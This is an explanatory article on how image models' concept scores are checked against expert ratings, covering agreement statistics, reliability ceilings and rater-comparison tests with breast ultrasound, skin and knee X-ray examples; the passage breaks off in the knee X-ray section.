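# Comparing learned concepts with expert ratings of image features

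## What concept ratings are and how a model is scored against them

In research on image recognition, a concept is a visual feature that people can name and judge in an image, such as a bone spur on a knee X-ray or a ragged edge on a breast mass. Some image models output a score for each of several named concepts, either as a step toward a final answer (such as "this mass is probably cancer") or as an explanation of one. To rely on those scores, users need to know whether the model's "ragged edge" matches what a radiologist means by the term. Researchers usually check this by having experts judge the same images and comparing their judgments with the model's scores. A rating is one person's judgment of one concept in one image, on a stated scale. Researchers use one or more ratings to build the reference standard, the label against which they score the model.

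In breast ultrasound, for example, radiologists describe a mass using BI-RADS, a standard vocabulary from the American College of Radiology. For ultrasound, it covers five properties of the mass: its shape, its orientation to the skin, its margin, its echo pattern (how its interior reflects sound) and its posterior features (brightening or shadow behind it). In *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues built a model that finds a mass, scores these five concepts and then predicts cancer from the scores. They used 8,854 images from 994 women and took the women's cancer status from a tumour registry.

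### Kinds of concept detector

A concept detector is any part of a model that outputs a score for a named concept. The breast ultrasound system is a concept bottleneck model, an older design that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived for modern neural networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One function, g, turns the image x into a list of concept scores, and another, f, turns that list into the final prediction. The output is f(g(x)), so the image affects the prediction only through the concept scores.

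Training such a model requires images with both a final label and concept ratings. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. The independent scheme fits f to the human ratings and fits g separately. The sequential scheme fits g first, then fits f to g's outputs. The joint scheme minimises both errors together, with a weight λ on the concept errors. They measured concept accuracy, which is how well the predicted concepts match the reference standard, averaged over concepts. If λ is small, training can pull the concept scores away from the named features and towards whatever helps the final prediction. Concept leakage occurs when the scores contain information about the final label beyond what the named concepts express.

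A researcher can fit a linear probe to a network that was already trained without any concepts. Alain and Bengio introduced the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The researcher collects images with and without the concept, runs them through the network, records the activations (the internal numerical values) at one layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations, and the vector perpendicular to it points towards more of the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues named this the concept activation vector in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). In one of their tests, as few as 30 example pictures per concept were enough. But even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so they typically repeated the fit 500 times with different random counterexamples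 and kept only concepts that gave consistent results.

Probes don't require retraining the model, but they are less accurate. Koh and colleagues fitted probes to a standard bird classifier and got an average concept error of 0.09, compared with 0.03 for bottleneck models trained on labels for the same concepts.

Image-text models can score concepts without concept ratings. Developers train them on pictures paired with text, so that a picture and a fitting description map to nearby vectors. The score for a concept is then the similarity between the vector for its name and the vector for the image. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes bottleneck models that build on such systems and need no manual annotation. Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*,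 warn that automatically generated concept lists can omit clinically important features or introduce spurious correlations.

Their own comparison on breast ultrasound gave mixed results. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). In telling malignant from benign masses, a bottleneck model without labelled concepts reached 0.600 and one with labelled concepts reached 0.848, but a label-free model with an added adapter for medical images reached 0.879. These scores measure diagnosis, so they are at best indirect evidence about the concepts.

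### How experts produce the ratings

Rating starts with a written definition of the concept and instructions for borderline cases. The definition determines what a match between the model and the ratings can show. Bunnell and colleagues had their radiologist use the BI-RADS vocabulary, then reduced each property to two values, one typical of benign masses and one for everything else. Their "margin" concept therefore separates well-defined margins from all others. A high score on it is not evidence that the model can distinguish a spiculated margin, which has spikes radiating outwards, from a blurred one.

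The raters then train, often on practice images that they discuss before rating the real set. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) explain why this matters in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*: two people may give different scores because they see different things or because they use the steps of the scale differently, and most agreement statistics assume that the steps mean the same to everyone.

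Raters can use several kinds of scale. They may mark a concept as present or absent, or choose an ordered grade such as none, mild, moderate or severe, where the steps may not be equally large. They may give a continuous value, such as a length in millimetres. They may also compare two images and say only which shows more of the concept, and an algorithm then turns many such comparisons into a ranking.

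Blinding keeps information from outside the image out of the ratings. A radiologist who knows that a biopsy found cancer may well see a more ragged margin, and the rating then includes some of the diagnosis that the model is supposed to derive from it. In the ultrasound study, the radiologist saw neither the tissue result nor the patient's identity.

The number of raters depends mostly on money. One radiologist, with eight years of experience reading breast ultrasound, annotated all 10,291 of the team's initial images, and a colleague read 900 of them under the same blinding. Comparing their ratings of those 900 images gives a measure of inter-rater agreement, or agreement between different people. Measuring intra-rater agreement, or how consistent one person's ratings are, requires the same rater to read some images again, preferably after enough time to forget them.

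When an image has several ratings, an aggregation rule combines them into one label, and the choice of rule can change that label. Suppose three raters give 1, 2 and 5 on a five-point scale, and the researchers count anything above 2.5 as "present". The concept is present if they use the mean, which is 2.67, but absent if they use the median, which is 2. Geijer and colleagues regard a mean of ordered grades as meaningless because the size of the steps between grades is unknown, though researchers routinely compute such means.

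Experts can also resolve disagreements by adjudication instead of arithmetic, discussing a disputed image until they agree on a label. Geijer and colleagues see a bias here too, because the more experienced rater may sway the less experienced one. Both methods produce a hard label, which is a single value per concept, whereas a soft label records how the experts' ratings varied.

A study also needs a rule for images that its raters are unsure about. Bunnell and colleagues dropped 172 images because the radiologist was unsure where a lesion was or how to classify it. This is a defensible way to get clean labels, but it makes their test images somewhat easier than the ones a clinic would supply.

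### What the ratings are for

Ratings can serve as training targets, which g learns to reproduce, or as a benchmark for testing the model on held-out images. They can also serve as corrections at test time. A user who sees that the model has scored a concept wrongly can overwrite the score, and f then recomputes the final prediction.

The breast ultrasound study used one radiologist's ratings to train the model, test it and correct it. If that radiologist has a habit that colleagues do not share, the model can learn it, and the scores would not reveal it because the test ratings and corrections reflect the same habit.

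Expert ratings can be used to correct a model's concept scores as well as to benchmark them, but an accurate correction helps only if f uses the number in the way the rater meant it. Bunnell and colleagues corrected wrong concept scores in two ways. Moving each score just past the midpoint, to 0.51 in favour of the right answer, raised the AUROC for cancer from 0.863 to 0.885 in the simplest version of the model. Moving it to 0.99 lowered the AUROC to 0.839, although the corrections came from the same ratings. They think this was probably because the cancer classifier had learned from graded scores and had to extrapolate when it received extreme ones. Koh and colleagues saw something similar in a knee X-ray model trained with very little weight on the concepts. Its error rose slightly when they replaced its concept scores with the true values.

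### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of images on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand and it flatters the raters, because some agreement would arise even if they ignored the images. Cohen's kappa subtracts that part:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and less agreement than chance gives a negative value.

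Suppose two radiologists judge 100 images for one concept and agree on 90, both answering "present" on 5 and "absent" on 85. If each answers "present" on half of the 10 disputed images, each has answered "present" 10 times and "absent" 90 times in total. Two people answering at those rates without regard to the image would agree with probability P_e = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If the 90 agreements were instead 45 "present" and 45 "absent", each radiologist would use both answers half the time, P_e would fall to 0.50, and kappa would be 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

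*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) includes the lopsided table as a test case, with the labels reversed. It also includes a more extreme case, where kappa drops to −0.05 because the raters agree on 90 images, all in one category, and disagree on the other 10.

Statisticians call this a paradox, and some treat it as a defect of kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* reports the objection that kappa's model of chance agreement is unrealistic because it assumes that raters always guess. One alternative statistic, Gwet's AC1, is 0.88 on the lopsided table.

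The low kappa is informative when checking a concept, though. The two radiologists gave 20 "present" answers between them, and only 10 of those matched a "present" from the other radiologist. When one radiologist said the concept was present, the other agreed half the time, compared with 90% in the balanced case. A detector that outputs "absent" for every image would agree with either radiologist on 90 of the 100 images, as often as they agree with each other, but its kappa would be 0.

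A drawback of kappa is that its value depends on how common the concept is. Geijer and colleagues conclude that kappa values from different studies can be compared only broadly, and the usual labels for those values ("fair", "moderate", "substantial") should be read with the same caution.

Weighted kappa extends kappa to ordered grades by giving partial credit when two grades are close. With linear weights, a disagreement between grades 1 and 5 counts four times as much as one between 1 and 2, and with quadratic weights it counts sixteen times as much. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the amount expected by chance. The same ratings can give very different values under different weights, so a reported value is hard to interpret unless the paper names the weights.

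Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. The raters can differ from image to image, but every image must have the same number of ratings. P_o is the share of rater pairs that agree on an image, averaged over all images. To get P_e, the researcher squares each category's share of all ratings and adds the squares. The statistic ignores the order of the categories, so it treats a disagreement between "none" and "mild" the same as one between "none" and "severe".

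The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits grades and continuous values. It is the share of the total variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between images:

ICC = V_images / (V_images + V_raters + V_residual)

V_raters is the variation from some raters scoring consistently higher than others, and V_residual is the remaining variation. Suppose the three parts are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. A single rater then has an ICC of 0.60. Averaging three raters divides the last two parts by three and raises the ICC to 0.82. This increase is the main statistical argument for paying several raters.

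The consistency version of the ICC leaves V_raters out of the denominator. If one radiologist always grades one step higher than another, consistency can be perfect while absolute agreement is poor. An ordinary correlation coefficient is also unaffected by this constant difference, and Geijer and colleagues advise against using it as a measure of agreement. Readers cannot interpret an ICC if the paper does not name the version.

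Bunnell and colleagues published the agreement between their two radiologists and the model's score for each concept. They calculated the agreement, measured as kappa, on 620 lesions that both radiologists had outlined in roughly the same place.

| Concept | Kappa between two radiologists | AUROC of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.730 | 0.916 |
| Echo pattern | 0.701 | 0.921 |
| Shape | 0.675 | 0.901 |
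| Orientation | 0.568 | 0.842 |
| Posterior features | 0.309 | 0.616 |

The concepts fall in almost the same order in both columns. Five concepts are too few to prove much, and the kappas partly depend on how common each feature is. Still, it is hard to attribute the poor result for posterior features to the model alone. Noisy ratings are harder to learn from, and they also impose a reliability ceiling on the test, which is the highest agreement that even a perfect detector could be expected to show.

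### Reliability and validity

All of these statistics measure reliability, which is how closely repeated ratings of the same images agree. Validity is how well a rating measures the property it is meant to measure. Geijer and colleagues add that establishing validity requires an external criterion, something other than more ratings of the same kind.

High reliability does not imply validity, because raters can share an error. Two radiologists who learned from the same teacher may both mistake a certain imaging artefact for a bone spur. Their kappa could be 1 on a set of images where both are wrong. More raters with the same training would not help, since averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. A model trained on their labels would reproduce the mistake and score very well against those labels.

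The opposite problem, inconsistent ratings, is easier to detect. If raters give different answers when they rate the same images again, their ratings cannot closely track any property, however the concept is defined.

A final diagnosis can often be checked against an external criterion, such as the tumour registry in Bunnell and colleagues' study. There is no laboratory test for "irregular shape", and the concept is largely what trained people see under an agreed definition. Researchers can therefore argue for validity only indirectly, for example by asking whether the ratings fit a physical measurement or predict something they ought to predict. Geijer and colleagues suggest including raters with different levels of experience, which at least shows whether a label depends on a narrow group.

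### Four meanings of a match

A claim that a model's concept matches the human one can mean that the model gives the same score as a particular rater or a consensus of raters, that it bases its score on the same evidence in the image, or that the concept plays the same role in the final decision. Most published comparisons test whether the model's scores agree with those of a rater or a consensus, but readers tend to take the claim to mean that the evidence or the concept's role in the decision is the same.

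The AUROC column in the breast ultrasound study measures agreement with one rater, so it partly reflects that rater's habits. Using a consensus instead removes some of those habits, but it compares the model with a judgment that perhaps no individual made. A model can agree more with a single rater than with the consensus, or the reverse. Koh and colleagues point out that the concept values in their knee data mostly came from a single radiologist, whereas earlier studies had found that networks like theirs agreed with a consensus grade about as well as individual radiologists did.

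A model can arrive at the right score without using the same image evidence as the raters, by relying on something that merely accompanies the concept. Koh and colleagues note that models which learn such spurious correlations can still reach high concept accuracy if the test set contains the same correlations. They also cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared against its own type of background in training, and then shuffled the backgrounds at test time. Average concept error was about 0.07, compared with 0.03 on the original photographs. Wing colour does not depend on scenery, so the detectors had probably learned to use some of the scenery, though part of the increase may come from the pasted images looking odd.

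Concept vectors can have the same problem. Kim and colleagues learned a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. Pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because some of the executives wore pinstriped suits.

The concept's role in the decision is the hardest of the four to establish. A probe that reads a concept from a network's activations with high accuracy shows that the information is present, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, stresses that the model may not depend on it.

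Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, demonstrated the gap between what probes can decode and what affects the output in a network trained to count simple shapes. They copied activations from the run on one image into the run on another and checked whether the predicted count changed. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those activations did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, probes were much less accurate on the same patches, but swapping the activations did change it. The images were artificial and a count is not an expert's concept, so the experiment does not show how often decodability and causal effect differ in medical models.

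In a strict bottleneck model, all information passes through the concepts, but developers often relax this constraint. Bunnell and colleagues tried adding a side channel, one extra unit tied to no concept, and this model had the best uncorrected AUROC of their bottleneck versions, 0.875. Correcting the wrong concepts by the minimal method did not change that figure, and they infer that the cancer classifier ignores the BI-RADS features in favour of the extra unit. "Ignores" is probably too strong, because the extreme corrections lowered the AUROC to 0.851. Still, a user who saw only this model's concept scores would have a poor idea of what drove its answer.

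Kim and colleagues offer a direct measurement for networks without a bottleneck. They calculate whether shifting the activations slightly along the concept vector raises or lowers the score for a given class. The TCAV score is the share of that class's images for which the class score rises.

They applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, the concepts that doctors use had high TCAV scores. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade also had a fairly high score, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at grade 1. She objected to how the model used the aneurysms, and its concept scores could have matched her own ratings perfectly without revealing this problem.

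## How rater disagreement limits the score a model can reach

In the breast ultrasound study, Bunnell and colleagues' model did worst on posterior features, the concept on which their two radiologists also agreed least. A model tested against inconsistent ratings loses points for failing to predict the raters' errors, and it could not recover those points by reading the images better. Researchers can estimate how many points are lost this way if they know how reliable the ratings are.

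### The ceiling for correlations

The calculation comes from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for test scores. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, carry the same model over to labels for machine learning. A rating is the true value of the concept in the image, T, plus an error, E. Assume that the errors average zero and are unrelated to T and to each other. If V_T is the variance of the true values across images and V_E is the variance of the errors, the reliability of a single rating is

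r = V_T / (V_T + V_E)

This is the intraclass correlation with differences between raters counted as error. Averaging k ratings leaves T alone and divides the error variance by k, so the reliability of the mean is

R_k = V_T / (V_T + V_E/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula. Now take a perfect detector, one that outputs T itself. Its covariance with the mean rating is V_T, because the errors are unrelated to T. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

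V_T / √(V_T × (V_T + V_E/k)) = √R_k

The reliability ceiling is √R_k, the expected correlation with the ratings for a detector whose scores correlate perfectly with T. For a weaker detector, whose scores have a correlation of c with T, the expected correlation is c × √R_k, as long as its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. Dividing an observed correlation by √R_k therefore estimates c.

Suppose r is 0.5. With one rating per image, the ceiling is √0.5, or 0.71. With four, the reliability of the mean is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8 and the ceiling is 0.89. A model that correlates at 0.70 with single ratings has an estimated c of 0.99, so its score on that test can hardly improve. A model that correlates at 0.70 with the mean of four ratings has an estimated c of only 0.78, and its score could still rise to 0.89. The first model is much better, and would score almost 0.89 against the mean of four ratings.

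Adding raters has the same effect on skin diagnoses. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), two individual dermatologists gave the same primary diagnosis 58% of the time, and two panels of three did so 71% of the time. The panels' labels were clearly more reproducible, although the formula doesn't apply directly because percent agreement is not a correlation.

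The ceiling applies to the concept scores. The final diagnosis has a separate limit if images with identical concept ratings can have different diagnoses.

### A measured ceiling

Published comparisons rarely report the highest score that rater disagreement allows a model to reach. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, measured this ceiling for street photographs from Huddersfield in northern England. Participants imagined standing at the spot and rated how safe they would feel, from 1 to 5. Two people who saw the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average. The participants were not experts and were rating a feeling about a place, so their ratings are probably less reliable than radiologists' would be.

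The team had 3,669 ratings of 494 images. They split each image's raters at random into two halves, averaged the ratings within each half, and correlated the two sets of averages across images. Over 2,000 random splits, the mean correlation was 0.356. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.525 for the full set of ratings, which corresponds to r = 0.138 for a single rating.

| Ratings per image | Highest correlation to expect |
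|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 7.4 (the study's mean) | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.87 |

These values are approximate. The square root of 0.525 is 0.72, slightly less than the 0.737 that Parkinson and colleagues report, which matches what the formula gives for 7.4 ratings at r = 0.138. The number of ratings per image also varied a lot. The 16 images that every participant was meant to see had about 64 ratings each, but most of the others had about five, for which the formula gives 0.67.

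Their classifier correlated with the mean ratings at 0.262, roughly a third of the ceiling set by rater disagreement. That disagreement explains part of the low correlation, but correcting for it raises the estimate only to 0.355, which is still weak.

Parkinson and colleagues then tried a second system, which had scored 44% better on the benchmark used for development. It reached 0.250 on the street ratings, no better than the first. They consider the near-tie consistent with a limit set by a shared external constraint rather than by either model. Rater noise is unlikely to be that constraint, since both systems scored far below the ceiling. Their predictions also correlated with each other at only 0.155, so the systems had learned largely different things. By the usual formula for sums, an equally weighted average of the two would correlate with the ratings at about 0.34. A better explanation,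 which the team also offers, is that the training data consisted of 49 images collected elsewhere.

### When the concept is present or absent

For yes-or-no concepts, errors in the reference standard distort the model's measured sensitivity (the share of "present" images that it catches) and specificity (the share of "absent" images that it clears), sometimes severely. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show the concept, and the reference standard has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, with errors that are independent of the model.

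| | Reference says present | Reference says absent |
|---|---|---|
| Concept truly present | 90 | 10 |
| Concept truly absent | 90 | 810 |

A perfect detector labels exactly the 100 images that show the concept as "present". The reference has 180 images marked "present", and the detector matches 90 of them, so its apparent sensitivity is 50%. It matches 810 of the 820 marked "absent", so its apparent specificity is 98.8%. A reader would conclude that the detector misses half the cases.

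A perfect detector's apparent sensitivity is low because the concept is rare. A 10% error rate on the 900 images without the concept produces as many false "present" labels as correct ones. If half the images showed the concept, the same reference would give a perfect detector 90% on both measures. A majority vote of three such readers, with independent errors, raises the reference's own sensitivity and specificity to 97.2%, but the perfect detector's apparent sensitivity rises only to 79%.

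A second human reader with 90% sensitivity and specificity, and errors independent of the first reader's, would also have an apparent sensitivity of 50%. The two readers would both say "present" on 81 of the images that show the concept and 9 of those that don't, for a total of 90 of the 180 images that the reference marks as present. The second reader and the perfect detector differ only in apparent specificity (89% against 99%), so a study that reported "sensitivity equal to a radiologist's" could be describing either of them.

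### Why a model can agree with an expert better than a colleague does

If two raters correlate with each other at 0.5, a perfect detector correlates with either of them at 0.71, because comparing the raters involves both sets of errors and comparing the detector with a rater involves only one. A model can therefore agree with experts more than they agree with each other, although researchers sometimes treat agreement between experts as the ceiling. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) repeats the suggestion that if experienced dermatologists disagree about 10% of an image, an algorithm cannot reasonably be expected to agree with more than 90% of any one expert's labels. But if two equally accurate raters with independent errors agree on 90% of yes-or-no judgments, each is right about 95% of the time, so a perfect detector would agree with each on about 95%.

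A model can agree with a radiologist more often than a second radiologist does, even if it is imperfect and sees nothing in the image that the second radiologist misses. Suppose 70% of radiologists would call a certain kind of margin irregular. Two radiologists chosen at random agree on such an image with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a model that always answers "irregular" agrees with a random radiologist 70% of the time. A model trained on many people's ratings tends to learn to give the most common answer.

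This advantage disappears as opinion approaches an even split. At 50–50, any answer agrees with a randomly chosen rater half the time, so the test can't distinguish better answers from worse ones. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues more generally that when the reference is very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random.

### Leaving one rater out

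A fair comparison scores the model and the human against the same reference, which must not include the human's own rating. An early comparison did include it. Kong, Shen and colleagues (2016), in *Photo Aesthetics Ranking Network with Attributes and Content Adaptation*, collected five crowd workers' ratings of each of 10,000 photographs and trained a model to predict the average. The model's rank correlation with the average was 0.678. The mean correlation for individual workers was nearly the same, at 0.674, and for those who had rated more than 200 images it was 0.711. But each worker's own rating made up a fifth of the average. A rough calculation with the formulas above suggests that leaving it out would have lowered the typical worker's correlation to about 0.45, so the model probably did clearly better than the typical worker, at least on consistency.

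In a leave-one-rater-out comparison, the researcher removes one rater, scores both the model and that rater against the others, and repeats this for every rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this into a formal test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They designed it for language models that replace human annotators, but it works for any source of scores. It needs at least three human raters and, in their experience, usually 50 to 100 items.

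For each image, the researcher measures how close the model and the removed rater each are to the remaining raters. For categories, closeness is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same answer. For numerical ratings, it is the root mean squared difference with the sign reversed. The model's advantage probability is the share of images on which it does at least as well as the removed rater. The rater's advantage probability is the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model, so ties count for both. The researcher then tests whether the rater's probability exceeds the model's by less than ε, an allowance for the extra cost of hiring a person. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model passes if, after a correction for running several tests, the result favors it over at least half the raters.

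Because of the allowance, a pass means that the model is good enough given its price. Suppose the model is strictly closer to the other raters on 12 of 100 images, the removed expert is strictly closer on 20, and they tie on 68. Ties count for both, so the advantage probabilities are 0.80 for the model and 0.88 for the expert. The expert's lead of 0.08 is below the allowance of 0.2, the test statistic is −2.1, and the p-value is about 0.02. Before the correction, the model wins against this expert even though the expert was closer on more images.

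Calderon and colleagues also prove that a model achieves the best possible score by outputting the raters' majority vote for categories and their mean for numbers. A model can therefore achieve this score even when the raters' collective answer is wrong.

In one of the ten data sets, six trained annotators scored skin lesion images on five features related to melanoma. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, won against all six annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4o won against none, although their correlations with the ratings were fairly close, at 0.73 and 0.67. All the models tested passed the test on colour features but struggled with shape features, such as asymmetry and border irregularity. Those models are now old, but a newer model could also pass overall while failing on a particular concept.

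The test works best when the same people rate everything, which isn't the case in many data sets. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) needed cases with usable diagnoses from three dermatologists each. Of 716 candidate cases, 318 had images that all three had judged gradable, and only 78 of those had labels that the researchers could separate by dermatologist. These 78 had more possible diagnoses and lower confidence than the 240 left out, so the comparison covered an unusually difficult group.

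*AltRA-Test* (2026) relaxes the requirement. It draws several human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and tests whether the swap lowers agreement by more than a small amount. Across 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in about half of the setups.

### Estimating the truth instead of assuming it

A majority vote gives every rater the same weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed an alternative that gives each rater a table with the probability of each answer for each true label. An algorithm starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate every rater's table and how common the concept is. It then uses those estimates to recalculate the probability of each label for each image, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

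The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose a concept is present in 10% of images, two raters are right 70% of the time, and a third is right 95% of the time. The first two answer "present" and the third answers "absent". The weight for "present" is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.00245, and the weight for "absent" is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.077. The probability that the concept is present is therefore 0.00245 / (0.00245 + 0.077), or about 3%.

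GLAD, a later model that Chew and colleagues describe, adds to this scheme by also estimating how difficult each item is. STAPLE applies a similar idea to outlines drawn on medical images, weighting each annotator by estimated sensitivity and specificity.

All of these methods estimate each rater's reliability mainly from agreement with the other raters. If two of three raters share a mistaken habit and the third is right, the algorithm will tend to mark the third as unreliable. The basic version also assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true label, which is doubtful when some images are harder than others. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) uses a Dawid–Skene table to simulate nine dermatologists per image, and acknowledges the simplification that the simulated confusion depends on the diagnosis and not on the individual image's appearance.

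In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) adjust a model's score for uncertainty about the correct label. Suppose that two of three raters mark a concept as present. Most comparable raters would probably agree, but three answers are too few to be sure. If we start with no preference for either answer, the probability that "present" is the majority view is 69%. If six of nine raters marked it as present, the probability would be 83%. Stutz and colleagues call this probability the annotation certainty. In the first case, a model gets 0.69 points instead of a full point for answering "present", and 0.31 for answering "absent". The average of these scores over all images is the uncertainty-adjusted accuracy.

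They applied a more elaborate version to photographs of 419 skin conditions, for which dermatologists had supplied ranked lists of diagnoses. For one image with six lists, the top diagnosis could be either a haemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels) or a melanoma, depending on which plausible reading of the lists the method drew. For at least a quarter of the images, the certainty was well below 1. A classifier's accuracy could differ by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable readings. The order of their four classifiers also changed when the scoring included lower-ranked diagnoses as well as the first.

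The method needs a setting for how much to trust the raters. Stutz and colleagues could not determine the right value from the data, so they reported results over a range. Setting the trust to infinity makes every label certain, which is in effect what a study does when it reduces its ratings to one label per image. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) adds that scoring against a single label favours models that match it over models that predict realistic uncertainty.

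To explain why raters disagree, Chew and colleagues split the error in a label into parts caused by the item (such as a blurred image), the rater (such as a habit of grading high) and the occasion (such as tiredness). They found evidence of all three in a data set of judgments about sentences, so the sizes they estimated are weak evidence about images. The split is still useful for planning a study. Having the same person rate an image again averages out the effect of the occasion. Adding raters averages out the effects of both the occasion and the rater. Neither removes the effect of the item, which influences every rater.

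Their framework also covers tasks in which the true answer may differ between people. Rating the street photographs could be such a task, because two pedestrians who feel differently about the same alley may both be reporting accurately. The ceiling for predicting the average pedestrian's rating would still be correct, but part of what the formula counts as error would be real differences between individuals.

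### Where the assumptions fail

None of the methods in this section can distinguish errors that all raters share from the real concept. Suppose that 30% of the variance in single ratings comes from the real concept, 20% from mistakes that the images cause all raters to make, and 50% from independent errors. Two raters correlate at 0.5, because the shared mistakes make them agree, and the calculated ceiling is 0.71. A detector that tracks the real concept perfectly would reach only √0.3, or 0.55, while one that had also learned the shared mistakes would reach 0.71. With a very large panel of raters, the first detector would reach 0.77 and the second would get a perfect score of 1, despite its mistakes.

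Shared mistakes do occur. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examines magnified images of skin lesions that neural networks consistently misclassify. Dermatologists' kappa with the recorded diagnosis was 0.61 on control images and 0.08 on the difficult ones. Their agreement with each other fell less, from 0.456 to 0.275. The two kinds of agreement were measured with different versions of kappa, so a close comparison is unreliable, but shared errors would produce this pattern. The networks and the dermatologists also made errors on the same images, so the independence assumed in the worked examples did not hold there.

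The ceiling also depends on which images the researchers choose. Reliability, r, is V_T / (V_T + V_E), where V_T is the variance of the true values in the test set and V_E is the variance of the raters' errors. If the two variances are equal, r is 0.5. If the test set contains only borderline images and V_T is a quarter as large, r is 0.2 and the ceiling for one rating is 0.45. If it contains mostly clear-cut cases and V_T is four times as large, r is 0.8 and the ceiling is 0.89. The raters' error variance is the same in all three sets, so a ceiling from one data set can't be applied to another.

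The limit that rater disagreement sets also does not transfer between groups of raters. Parkinson and colleagues note that splitting one group of participants in half gives a limit on agreement with that group only. When Kong and colleagues tested their model on a different collection of photographs with different raters, its rank correlation fell from 0.678 to 0.157. They suggest that both the raters' tastes and the kinds of photograph differed.

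A constant offset, such as scoring every image one grade too high, does not lower a correlation, and stretching or squeezing the scale does not lower a rank correlation either. Kong and colleagues count this as an advantage of rank correlation, because they do not need to calibrate the model's scores precisely against human ratings. But it can hide a fault in a concept bottleneck model, because if the final classifier learned from human grades, a shift of one grade in its inputs can change the diagnosis. Such a shift does change the squared differences used in the alternative annotator test.

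Finally, a model can learn the errors in its reference labels. If the detector in the 1,000-image example had learned all the reference's errors, it would score 100% on both measures, even though half its "present" answers would be wrong. The risk is greatest when the same person labels the training and test sets, as in the breast ultrasound study. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* warns that a model built this way on one pathologist's annotations may do poorly elsewhere. A score well above the calculated ceiling is a warning sign, because a model whose errors are independent of the raters' should score that high only by luck or if the ceiling was poorly estimated. Testing against raters who did not label the training set would reveal one rater's habitual errors, but not errors common to the whole profession.

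Correcting the reference ratings can also make them depend on the models being scored. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), experts rated written arguments, and the main rater reviewed her largest disagreements with the strongest language models. This catches oversights with little effort but misses any mistakes she shares with those models, so the corrected ratings may favour them over models that made different mistakes.

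## Knee X-rays: radiologists' grades and the pain they do not explain

The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) is an American study of 4,796 people aged 45 to 79 who had osteoarthritis of the knee, in which the cartilage wears away, or were at high risk of it. Researchers X-rayed their knees every year, radiologists graded the films, and the participants reported how much each knee hurt. Researchers can therefore compare a model with the radiologists' grades and with the pain, which the participants reported themselves and nobody inferred from the X-rays.

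### How the radiologists graded the films

The main rating for knee osteoarthritis on X-rays is the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a five-step scale from 1957. *Incidence and related risk factors of radiographic knee osteoarthritis* summarises the steps. Grade 0 means no signs of the disease, and grade 1 means possible bone spurs. Grade 2 means definite spurs and possible narrowing of the space between the bones. Grade 3 means moderate spurs, definite narrowing or both. Grade 4 means large spurs, severe narrowing or sclerosis, which is hardened bone. Doctors usually count grade 2 and above as osteoarthritis.

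The clinics graded the films first, to assign participants to groups. Readers at Boston University then graded them again, and *H1-antihistamines are associated with lower prevalence of radiographic knee osteoarthritis* notes that the two sets of grades could differ. The Boston University readers did not see clinical data. *Bone shape mediates the relationship between sex and incident knee osteoarthritis* reports that they graded the films from all five visits together, knowing which was the first but not the order of the rest. It gives a kappa of 0.7 for the grade at a single visit.

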